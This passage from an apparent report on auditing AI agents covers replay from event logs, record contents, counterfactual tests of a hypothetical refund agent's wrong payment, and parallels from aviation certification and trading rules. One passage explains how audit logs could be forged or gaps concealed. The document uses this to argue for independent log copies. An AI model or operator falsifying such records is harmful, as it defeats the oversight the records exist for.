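### Rebuilding a run from an event log

Recorded replay avoids these problems because it doesn't require the model to produce the same output again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes how this works in ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents. ActiveGraph treats the log as the only authoritative copy of the run and computes everything else from it, including the agent's current state, whereas most agent software writes its log as a by-product.

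The program logs each event, such as a request to the model, the model's response, a tool call or its result, and never edits earlier events. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp, the component that produced it and a pointer to the event that triggered it. An auditor could start from the $400 payment and follow the pointers back to the model response that triggered it, then to the failed policy search.

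To replay a run, ActiveGraph reruns the agent's ordinary code from the start. When the code is about to call the model, ActiveGraph computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The hash covers the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. ActiveGraph then finds the recorded request with the same hash and returns the stored response. It handles tool calls the same way, using the tool's name and arguments.

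This works only if the code around the model is deterministic. If the refund agent reads the date from the computer's clock and puts it in the request, a replay on a later date will produce a different hash, and the program will not find the stored response. ActiveGraph therefore requires code to take the time from the logged event. It does not check this in advance, but in strict mode it compares the replayed events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. So a weaker version of premise 3 still holds. Replaying an agent this way requires deterministic software around the model, which is much easier to provide than a deterministic model.

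ActiveGraph's demonstration researches three invented companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. When Nakajima ran it twice, the logs matched byte for byte. But both runs used stored responses that come with the software, so the match shows only that the mechanism works on a prepared example.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording agent runs as evidence. Its replay made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. The system substituted stored responses for model calls but not for tool calls. It had captured every model call and tool call that the test expected, but its records were only about 65% complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have left. Operators need to test replay before an incident, even though it is simple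 in principle.

### What the record has to hold

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) lists what a replayable record needs, including software versions, snapshots of the policy and the agent's memory, tool definitions, random seeds and the outside data the agent received. The table combines this list with the requirements in *Replayable Financial Agents* and in Hydari and Iqbal, and applies them to the refund.

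| What to record | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, the agent's program and its tools | Identify or restore the system that made the payment |
| The complete text of every request to the model | Check whether the 30-day rule reached the model |
| The arguments and full result of every tool call | See which order the agent looked up and what date came back |
| Errors, timeouts and retries, each as a separate event | Tell a search that failed from one that found nothing |
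| The model's raw output and the program's reading of it | Tell a mistake by the model from a mistake by the program |
| Temperature, seed and other sampling settings, as actually sent | Run the model again under the same conditions |

Hashes can't replace the content. A hash of the policy document would prove that someone had edited it since the payment, but the auditor could not recover the old wording from the hash.

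The logs behind Khatchadourian's study show how easily a record can be wrong or incomplete. They listed the temperature of the Claude models as zero, although the requests had not set one. When the program could not find a valid decision in a model's output, it filled in a default ("quarantine" for data operations), and the logs did not mark which decisions were defaults. The three matching decisions about the negative price may therefore include some that the model never made.

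Worse, when a case's decision changed between runs, the program rewrote that case's log and left the tool outputs blank. Those are the cases an investigator would most want to examine. Khatchadourian reports all of this and limits the analysis to decisions and tool names, which the logs preserved. A company under investigation might not notice such gaps, or might have reasons not to mention them.

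An auditor also needs to know whether the record can be trusted. In June 2026 Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven products for tracing agents and found none that offered cryptographic protection against later changes to stored traces. NovaFabric adds a digital signature and a trusted timestamp to each run, and it detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. But whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record. If the retailer holds the key, the signature is good evidence that nobody else altered the log, but weaker evidence that the retailer didn't.

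Determinism would help a little in detecting a forged record. An auditor with the original model and set-up could run the model on the recorded context and check that it produced the recorded output. With a stochastic model, the auditor could only check that the output was plausible. A forger could pass the stricter test by altering the context, running the model on it and recording the new output, so the auditor would still want an independent copy of the log.

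### Testing what caused the act

The record shows that the policy search failed and that the agent then paid, but not whether the agent would have refused if the search had worked. The only direct way to test that counterfactual is to rerun the agent with a working search and everything else unchanged.

Accident investigators define causes in similar terms. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas Flight 72, calls something a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. (A factor also counts if it led to another contributing factor.)

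Nakajima describes a convenient way to run such tests, called forking. The program copies the log up to a chosen event, the investigator changes something, and the agent continues live from there. If the change is at step 150 of a 200-step run, the program reuses the stored responses for the first 149 steps, and the agent runs only the remaining steps live. The auditor could fork the refund run at the policy search, insert the 30-day rule as the result, and see whether the agent still pays the refund.

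With a stochastic agent, one fork proves very little, because the agent might pay or refuse by chance whether or not the policy matters. The auditor has to repeat the test with and without the policy and compare how often the agent pays.

Suppose the auditor runs the agent 200 times from the failed search and it pays in 60 runs, or 30%. When the auditor inserts the policy, the agent pays in 4 of 200 runs, or 2%. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

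The same figures also help explain the original payment. If 4 runs in 200 pay even with the policy, then at most about 4 of the 60 payments made without it would have happened anyway. The other 56, or 93%, happened only because the policy was missing. The original payment was also made without the policy, so there is roughly a 93% chance or better that a working search would have prevented it, which easily meets a standard of "probably".

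The auditor did not need to reproduce the original payment in this test. The runs only had to use the same model and settings, so that the frequency of each outcome reflected how likely it was at the time. Premise 2 therefore fails even for the words "and why", where its support was strongest.

A careful test of whether the policy caused the refusal takes many runs, whether or not the agent is deterministic. Suppose the auditor runs a deterministic agent once with the policy and once without, and it refuses only with the policy. The agent can still be so close to switching between two answers that almost any change to the text may change its answer. It might also have refused if the search had returned a paragraph about gift cards. To rule that out, the auditor would have to try irrelevant text of about the same length and several wordings of the policy.

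Repeated sampling has drawbacks that a deterministic agent avoids. If the agent makes a particular mistake only once in 1,000 runs, the auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and far more to find out what makes it likelier. Sampling also gives only a probability. Nobody can say for certain what the agent would have done that day if it had been shown the policy, because the same context could have led to either action. With a deterministic agent, that question has a definite answer, which is a real advantage where a forum insists on certainty about a single case.

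A more detailed log can reduce this work. Some model interfaces return each token's probability along with the text. If the log had stored these probabilities, the auditor could see at once whether paying was the likely choice at that point or a fluke, but not what would have changed the agent's choice.

### What can prevent a rerun

Most obstacles to re-execution would remain even if the agent were deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or database row from changing. For the refund, the record can supply the old values, and the auditor can run the agent against a copy of the payment system that moves no money. This is harder for an agent that browses the live web or negotiates with another company's agent. Once the test run departs from the original, the auditor has to guess how the website or the other agent would have responded.

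Losing the model is more serious. Providers update and withdraw models, and a customer who rents one cannot keep a copy. Even a company that runs an open model may not know afterwards which version it used. Some of Khatchadourian's logs identify models only by local names, including one that ends in "latest", and these names can point to different weights over time.

If the model is no longer available, the auditor can still use recorded replay to establish what the agent did. But no one can test what caused the act, even if the agent was deterministic. The retailer could try the test on a successor model, which might show that missing policies tend to produce wrong payments, but that would be weak evidence about the agent that made the payment.

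Investigators need access to the old model more than they need determinism. Reproducing a run exactly also requires the old server set-up. Sampling the model repeatedly depends less on that set-up, because small rounding differences should barely change how often each output appears. A rule requiring companies or their providers to keep each model available for, say, two years after its last use would probably help investigators more than a rule requiring identical outputs.

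### Qantas Flight 72

Air accident investigators have long dealt with machines that are supposed to behave the same way every time. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 people seriously.

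The ATSB traced the accident to a combination of two faults. One of the three units that measured the aircraft's motion and the air around it began sending brief false values, or spikes, including some for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers, working as designed, responded to some of these spikes as if the aircraft were about to stall, and pushed the nose down.

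The computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. To guard against bad data, if either angle differed sharply from the others, they ignored new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without the usual check. A single spike was therefore harmless, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the start of the first was used in the calculation.

Investigators could reproduce this part of the failure. Airbus entered the recorded movements of the elevators (the tail surfaces that control pitch) into an engineering simulator, and the simulated aircraft moved as the real one had, which ruled out turbulence as the cause. It then entered the pilots' recorded control movements, which could not account for the elevators' movements.

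Finally, Airbus simulated two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The false reading was 50.6 degrees and the true one was 2.3, so the computers would have used an average of about 26 degrees. When the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds past the end of the remembered period, the simulated elevators moved as the real ones had. The second pitch-down was harder to match, and the simulation needed at least four spikes to do it.

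The simulations were counterfactual tests of the kind the refund auditor wants to run. They also filled a gap in the record, because Unit 1 sent the angle of attack 16 times a second but the flight data recorder stored it only once a second. Investigators never had the full pattern of spikes, but they could test candidate patterns because the control software responded to the same readings in the same way each time. This is probably the best argument for determinism, which is most useful to an investigator when the record is incomplete. However, a match shows only that a pattern could have caused the movement, and other patterns might have caused it too.

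No one could reproduce the fault in the measuring unit. Investigators X-rayed it, heated it, shook it, varied its power supply and exposed it to electromagnetic interference, but found nothing relevant to the accident. The unit's memory contained no fault messages from the flight. Restarting a unit cleared the fault, which had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, twice in this unit.

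The ATSB concluded from the pattern of false values that the unit's processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. It never established how this happened or what triggered it. It judged a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and interference all unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but the investigators did not have enough evidence to tell and could not find a practicable way to test the units for it.

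Rerunning the unit failed because nobody knew the complete input. If a particle did strike a chip, its path helped determine the output, but no recorder stored that path. The unit could then be called deterministic only if its input included the path, which no investigator could reconstruct. A software agent is less exposed to this problem because its inputs are mostly text that a program can save in full, but it still runs on physical computers that particles can strike.

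The investigation did not need to identify the original trigger to succeed. The ATSB identified the contributing factors, Airbus redesigned how its computers handle the angle of attack, and the maker of the measuring unit began improving its fault detection. It is not the ATSB's job to assign blame or liability, but forums that do could use the facts it established.

### What flight recorders supply

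The Qantas aircraft carried three recorders. The cockpit voice recorder kept the last two hours of sound, including alarms. The flight data recorder stored about 1,100 measurements and settings, and its 217 hours of data covered the accident and 24 earlier flights. The quick access recorder, which airlines fitted voluntarily to monitor their own operations, stored about 250 measurements and settings.

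The optional quick access recorder helped investigators tell which false values the faulty unit had passed to the rest of the aircraft as valid. When the unit marked a reading as invalid, the flight data recorder usually switched to a healthy unit, while the quick access recorder mostly went on storing the faulty unit's output, so investigators could compare the two. The quick access recorder could not store angles above 45 degrees correctly, however, and would save a spike of 50.6 degrees as 5.8. The flight data recorder did not store the pitch commands from the control computers, so investigators had to infer them.

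Investigators can also search records for similar events, which even a perfect rerun of one incident would not reveal. Airbus searched stored maintenance reports from A330 and A340 aircraft, going back to 2002, for the same pattern of fault messages. It found the three known cases and a fourth that proved to be unrelated. The retailer could search its logs in an afternoon for every payment that followed a failed policy search, and might find hundreds of wrong refunds.

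An agent's log can be more complete than a flight recorder's. A flight recorder has to sample angle of attack because it changes continuously, but an agent exchanges separate messages with its model and tools, and a program can save all of them. Airbus's engineers could read the rules in their software, but an agent's log can't provide a comparable account of the model's reasoning, since any reasons the model writes down are, as Drapeau noted, only more output.

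### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Like aviation rules, the EU's AI Act requires records. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, high-risk AI systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime. An agent that samples its tokens at random can meet this requirement as well as a deterministic one.

The duty does not apply yet. Lawmakers had set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the main high-risk rules, but standards and national authorities were not ready in time. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The logging duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the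 product laws in Annex I.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The rules cover a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether existing agents stay exempt may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, since many companies do that every few months.

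The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so this duty would not require the retailer to keep the log its auditor needs. The retailer would keep one only if it chose to, or if a customer, insurer or payment company demanded it.

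## What aviation certification requires of software and of neural networks

Aviation certification only partly supports requiring AI agents to be deterministic, though it looks like the best precedent because regulators examine airborne software before anyone may fly with it. Repeatable behaviour makes that software much easier to test, but the main standard assumes determinism more than it demands it, and determinism is not enough to win approval. A neural network with fixed weights can give the same output every time and still be unacceptable for critical functions, because nobody can say which requirement each weight serves.

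Certification matters for accountability before anything has gone wrong. The retailer may have to justify letting software pay out $400 without approval, and its best justification would be evidence, gathered before the agent went into service, that such mistakes were rare.

### Levels, traces and tests

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C (2011). RTCA, an American standards body, wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software is safe enough to fly. The amount of work it requires depends on how badly a software fault could affect the aircraft.

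| Level | Worst effect of a fault | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No requirement |

Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Many of them concern traceability in both directions. Suppose the retailer wrote its refund rule as ordinary code and followed the standard. It would link the requirement "refund only within 30 days of delivery" to the line that compares the two dates and to the tests of that line, and it would link each line of code back to a requirement. If a reviewer found a line that refunded any customer who mentioned a lawyer, and no requirement explained it, the retailer would have to remove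 or justify it.

Testers write the tests from the requirements, not from the code. They would try a claim on day 30, one on day 31, and one with no delivery date to see how the program handles bad data. The developer then measures structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests ran. This would again reveal the line about lawyers, because no test based on a requirement would run it.

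Level A requires the strictest form of coverage. For example, code might pay a claim only if it is made within 30 days and the customer has not already had a refund. Testing claims on day 10 and day 45, with no earlier refund, would run both the "pay" and "refuse" branches, but both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to check for earlier refunds. Level A therefore also requires a test of a day-10 claim that the retailer has already refunded, to show that the refund check affects the result by itself.

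### Where the rules ask for determinism

Current guidance calls for determinism most clearly in the case of multi-core processors. Programs on different cores compete for shared memory, so one can delay another even if they exchange no data. The problem resembles batching on a language-model server, where other people's requests can affect a result, although on an aircraft the main worry is delay. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) and EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) both define determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome, in a specific period of time and with repeatability. Both take this definition from an older standard for shared aircraft computers.

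This definition requires software to produce the same output for the same input, and adds a deadline for doing so. A flight-control computer that produces the right elevator command half a second late has failed, but a customer would hardly notice if the refund agent took 20 seconds one day and ten the next.

The guidance is not legally binding, and it does not apply if everything on the processor is at level D or E. Developers may propose features that it does not cover, such as letting software move between cores while it runs, but the FAA expects them to explain how they will still guarantee determinism. Separately, DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the software standard, let developers rely on a tool's unchecked output only if the tool was deterministic.

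For the airborne software itself, determinism is mostly an unstated assumption. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument that DO-178C implies but never states. At level D, the claim that the finished program meets its requirements has five premises, including that the program complies with the requirements, copes with abnormal inputs and works on its target computer. Determinism is not one of the five, but much of the evidence consists of test results, and a pass in the laboratory is good evidence about later flights only if the program would pass again. Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard often gives no reason why meeting its objectives should be sufficient, so it is unsurprising that this assumption was left unstated.

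*Determinism and autonomy in the National Airspace System* (Neidhoefer et al., 2007) reported that neither the literature nor the major committees had addressed determinism in autonomous systems, and proposed its own definitions. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) described a broader principle underlying certification, that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates. This is harder to do for stochastic programs, and for any program whose correct behaviour nobody can write down.

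Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) wrote *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a research report for the FAA. They defined a deterministic system as one whose future states involve no randomness, but then stopped using the word because it was too complex. They noted that every physical system has some randomness, such as sensor noise, and that the useful question is whether it appreciably changes the system's behaviour. For example, the exact moment at which a processor performs one addition may vary a great deal, as long as the whole calculation finishes before its deadline. They cared about whether engineers could understand, predict and verify the system.

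### What a single test settles

Suppose the retailer's testers give the agent the day-45 claim and it refuses to pay. If the agent is deterministic and the testers fixed the complete input, including the date, the policy text, the model and the server set-up, one run shows what the agent will do whenever it gets that input. If the agent is stochastic, one refusal is weak evidence, because an agent that wrongly pays one time in ten passes a single test 90% of the time.

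The testers can run the same claim repeatedly. If the agent fails with probability p, independently on each run, the chance that it passes n runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need enough runs that an agent failing exactly that often would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

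They therefore need 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 4,740 runs with no second failure to reach the same conclusion.

Testing a deterministic agent on 50 cases takes 50 runs. Testing a stochastic agent takes 149,750 runs if the testers want this assurance about each case separately, and they would have to start again whenever someone changed the model or its instructions. At ten cents a run, each round of testing would cost about $15,000. This saving in testing is the strongest practical reason in aviation's experience for wanting deterministic software.

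The saving disappears when the testers want to know how often the agent fails across real claims. They would draw 2,995 claims at random from the retailer's traffic and run each one once. If none failed, they could say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. The calculation is the same for both kinds of agent, because a stochastic agent adds its own randomness to the random choice of claims, but each run is still a single draw that passes or fails. The result holds only while future claims resemble the sample, and a new product line or a wave of fraud could change them.

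Engineers can test ordinary code on only a few inputs because they can tell from its structure which other inputs it will handle the same way. A tester who tries days 30 and 31 can read the line that compares the dates and see that day 46 will follow the same path as day 45. Determinism alone doesn't make this possible, since a deterministic language model might refuse on day 45 and pay on day 46 every time.

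Testing every possible input would solve this problem for a small enough deterministic program. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists exhaustive input testing in its contents as one of the standard's "alternative methods". A function with two 16-bit inputs and no memory of earlier inputs has about 4.3 billion cases, which a computer running a million tests a second would finish in 72 minutes. Adding a third 16-bit input would increase that to nearly nine years. A one-line email has far more possible versions than any computer could test.

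### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot show this even for deterministic software. By the same reasoning as above, a test would have to run for about three billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years, without a failure to give 95% confidence. A thousand computers testing in parallel would need about 342 years.

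Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and they also rejected the obvious ways to avoid such long tests. One is to install two programs written by separate teams. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistakes, especially in the hardest parts of a problem. Showing directly that double failures are that rare would still require running the pair for billions of hours.

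Engineers cannot measure the failure rate they care about, so DO-178C relies heavily on reviews, traces and coverage to find reasons in the design and the code to believe that the rate is low. The standard assigns levels of rigour to software, not failure rates.

The retailer has an easier problem. With 10,000 late claims a month, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten wrong payments a month, and 2,995 test runs are practical. A company whose agent makes frequent, cheap and reversible mistakes can justify deployment with statistics, even if the agent is stochastic. That justification fails for an agent whose rare mistakes could kill someone or empty a bank's reserves. Making the agent deterministic would not solve this problem, because the company would still have to explain why no untested input leads to disaster.

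### Why a deterministic network can still fail

Once developers stop training a neural network, its weights stay fixed, and each output comes from a fixed series of multiplications and additions. On suitable hardware, such a "frozen" model may be deterministic, as the aviation publication The Air Current notes in a glossary. Aircraft makers can achieve determinism more easily than the operator of a busy language-model server, because they choose the hardware and don't have to run other users' requests on it.

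People in the field nevertheless disagree about the word "deterministic". *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group writing a machine learning standard, describes AI software as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". By contrast, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". They add that a network responds consistently to similar inputs, but this is a claim about stability, which determinism does not guarantee. Their own list of difficulties includes unexpected behaviour in unusual conditions.

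*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that DO-178C's requirements fail for AI systems because those systems are non-deterministic. That may be part of the reason for a language model that samples its output. It cannot be the main reason for airborne networks, because the requirements also fail for a frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input.

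*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement a programmer wrote it to meet. A neural network's weights are set automatically by a training algorithm, and in practice nobody can match a particular weight to a particular function. If a network learned the retailer's 30-day rule, no single weight would contain the number 30, and a reviewer could not tell whether some other combination of weights makes the network pay customers who mention lawyers.

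Coverage also means little for a neural network, because the network performs the same arithmetic on every input. Its behaviour depends on the numbers in that arithmetic, not on which branch of the code runs. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which testing a network on one randomly chosen input ran 100% of its code. The developer would satisfy the rule after a single test and learn almost nothing about hidden behaviour.

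Level D avoids both obstacles. DO-178C has no structural coverage objective at that level, and the FAA notes that, unlike the previous edition, it does not require detailed "low-level" requirements or set an objective for source code there. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. The developer writes ordinary higher-level requirements, such as the accuracy the network must achieve, and tests the finished program against those. No level D objective then requires anyone to explain the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a data file, like a table of settings, but the developer would then have to verify every behaviour that the file could produce.

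The same obstacles would be much larger for a language model, which has billions of weights and requirements that are harder to state. Batch-invariant arithmetic would make the model's tests repeatable, but a reviewer still could not trace its weights to requirements. In the refund agent, the ordinary code that compares dates and blocks late payments could meet DO-178C's traceability and coverage requirements, but the language model could not.

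### Moving a network onto an aircraft

Developers usually train a network on one kind of computer and run it on another. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the software company Daedalean, calls it a fundamental requirement that guarantees about the network's performance still hold after this move. The two computers may add numbers in different orders, which can make their outputs differ slightly, as also happens on language-model servers.

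Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show that the outputs do not always have to match exactly. Suppose a network may be wrong by at most 100 feet, and on its test data the trained version is never wrong by more than 80. If the version on the aircraft differs from the trained one by at most 20 feet on each test, its error cannot exceed 100. In general, the permitted difference is

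ε = R − max |f(x) − f̂(x)|

where R is the largest acceptable error, f(x) is the correct answer and f̂(x) is the trained network's answer.

They describe several degrees of replication. A developer can specify only the mathematics, or add the number format, then the order of every operation, and finally the hardware that performs each one. With all of these specified, the two versions should agree bit for bit. Exact agreement is necessary if the trained network has already used up the whole allowance, leaving ε at zero. Otherwise, the developer can choose a less exact degree of replication and show that the remaining differences do no harm.

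An auditor who reruns an agent on different hardware could use a similar approach, setting in advance how much the scores may change and checking whether a change of that size could turn a refusal into a payment. This is harder for an agent than for a network that outputs an altitude, because when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small change can switch which one the agent picks.

### What the FAA and EASA have accepted

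The FAA has taken a case-by-case approach. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, developed a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function partly because little could go wrong. The pilot decides on the altitude, and the function is at level D.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins described to the FAA the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process, and provided test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how the company could show that the network met the regulations, and the FAA approved an "issue paper" recording the method. The approval covers a means of compliance, which is narrower than a finding that neural networks are safe in general. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only one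 component of a larger system. Darren Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

The case shows that regulators will accept a network whose individual weights nobody can explain if failure would have only minor consequences. It does not show how anyone would meet the requirements for traceability and coverage at a higher level. Collins could presumably also use the older algorithm to find the right answer for any test, while the retailer has no such method for most of its agent's conversation.

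EASA began by writing guidance. It would initially accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B, and only if developers trained the model in advance on labelled examples, a method called supervised learning, according to an EASA manager whom Bezzecchi and colleagues quote. The limit reflected how little experience the industry had with such systems and the lack of accepted ways to check them. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, lists among the challenges the "stochastic origin" of a model's behaviour. The phrase fits a frozen model, whose behaviour can come from a random training process even if it now repeats exactly. ("Level 1" and "Level 2" here describe how much the system assists or works alongside a human, and have nothing to do with levels A to E.)

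EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance instead of traces from requirements to weights. Developers have to document where the training data came from and whether it covers the conditions the system will meet, test the model on separate data, and give measurable limits on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. They also have to record data while the system is in service for accident investigators to use. If they change the hardware or software that runs the model, they must analyse which of their earlier evidence still holds. A company that rents a language model could not easily meet this condition.

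Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has its own list of six characteristics for a trained model. The list includes the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Repeatability is not on the list, probably because the FAA is starting with frozen models, for which developers can ensure repeatability by other means. In the terms used earlier for agents, both regulators mainly ask for evidence of correctness and stability.

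With a common standard, manufacturers would not have to do this work twice. EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering society, are drafting one under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. Its first edition will cover frozen models trained with supervised learning, and only at levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with publication due on 31 December. A companion document on reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train language-model agents, is due in June 2027.

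EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are meant to provide a framework that EASA can extend across aviation. The document is a proposal, so it does not bind manufacturers.

Another approach is to limit what an unexplained component can do. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, examined run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor checks the complex component and switches to a safe alternative if necessary. Engineers can then concentrate conventional certification on the monitor. The report still concluded that aviation needs new standards and certification processes for AI. The retailer's date check is a small monitor of this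 kind, and it prevents late refunds whether or not the agent is deterministic.

### ACAS X: uncertainty in the design, a fixed table in flight

A system can take full account of chance without acting at random. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the FAA, warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its designers could not know how an approaching pilot would fly, so they described the possible movements with probabilities. A computer on the ground then worked out the expected cost of each instruction in each situation:

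J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

Here s is the present situation, including the aircraft's relative height and climb rates, and a is an instruction. The immediate cost, c, is very large for a collision and small for an unnecessary alert. P is the probability that the next situation will be s′, and the sum covers every possible next situation. The last term assumes that the system will then choose the lowest-cost instruction, a′. The calculation works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest.

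Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and has a 2% chance of happening if the system stays silent. The expected penalty for staying silent is 200. If telling the pilot to climb carries a penalty of 50 but reduces the chance of a collision to 0.1%, the total expected penalty is 60. The system will tell the pilot to climb every time it estimates the situation in the same way. Probabilities can therefore decide an action without any random draw.

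The computer on the aircraft looks up the finished costs in a table. Because its sensors are imperfect, it weighs the entries by how likely each situation is, then gives the instruction with the lowest cost. The same sensor readings and earlier instructions lead to the same instruction. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for learning systems, in which an algorithm adapts during design and the developers then freeze the result.

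The refund agent could work the same way, asking for proof of delivery whenever its confidence about the delivery date falls below a set threshold. If it is 80% sure that a parcel arrived more than 30 days ago, it does not have to choose at random and refuse 80% of the time. Uncertainty about the facts is therefore a poor argument for random behaviour.

ACAS X also shows that making a network deterministic does little to explain it. The tables for the drone version were too large for many aircraft computers, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained neural networks to approximate them and reported needing about a thousandth of the storage. Both the table and the frozen network can be deterministic, but only the table has a separate entry that an engineer can look up for a particular encounter and compare with the calculation that produced it.

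### The A320 recall

Hardware faults can disrupt even software that has passed the strictest certification. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down and lost altitude, and the crew diverted to Tampa. At least 15 people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the flight controls. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a correction.

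EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. It identified a malfunction in an elevator and aileron computer, which helps move the control surfaces, as a possible contributing factor. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for limited flights to reach a maintenance base. For most aircraft, this meant reinstalling the previous software version, which took a few hours.

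The explanation in the headlines was uncertain. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, said that solar radiation had been at ordinary levels that day and suspected a cosmic ray from farther away. Particles from either source can change a stored 0 to a 1. The program may then follow its instructions perfectly but produce the wrong command because its data is corrupted. The ATSB had considered whether a particle caused the same kind of error in the measuring unit on Qantas Flight 72.

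Aircraft designers expect such faults, so they install several computers, compare their outputs and write software that checks for corrupted data. An older version of the program solved the problem, so the newer one was presumably worse at detecting or containing the corruption. Both versions would still have given repeatable results in an ordinary test.

The repair also depended on good records. DO-178C requires developers to identify and archive each version of their software, so Airbus still had the earlier version and airlines could find out which aircraft had the newer one. A retailer that rents its language model may be unable to return to an earlier version.

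## How trading rules hold firms to account for their algorithms

Trading firms have long let software act without asking a human first, often many times a second and with large sums at stake. Neither the EU's rules on algorithmic trading nor the main US rule requires that software to be deterministic. Firms must test their algorithms, limit the orders they can send, monitor them, and keep records that connect each order to an algorithm and to the people responsible for it. Two failures, the flash crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital losses of 2012, suggest that these controls matter more than determinism. These controls are harder to apply to an agent that writes emails than to trading software.

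### What the EU rules require

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, covers algorithmic trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, supplies much of the detail. Since January 2018, it has applied to investment firms whose computers decide the price, size, timing or another feature of an order with little or no human intervention. The table lists the main controls in RTS 6, with invented counterparts for the refund agent.

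| Control | What a trading firm must do | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test each algorithm away from the live market, before deployment and after any substantial update | Run the agent on sample claims with the payment tool disconnected |
| Change records | Record the date and nature of each material change, and who made and approved it | Do the same for the model, its instructions and its tools |
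| Limits at launch | Cap the number of instruments and venues, the size of orders and the positions held | Start with one product line and small refunds |
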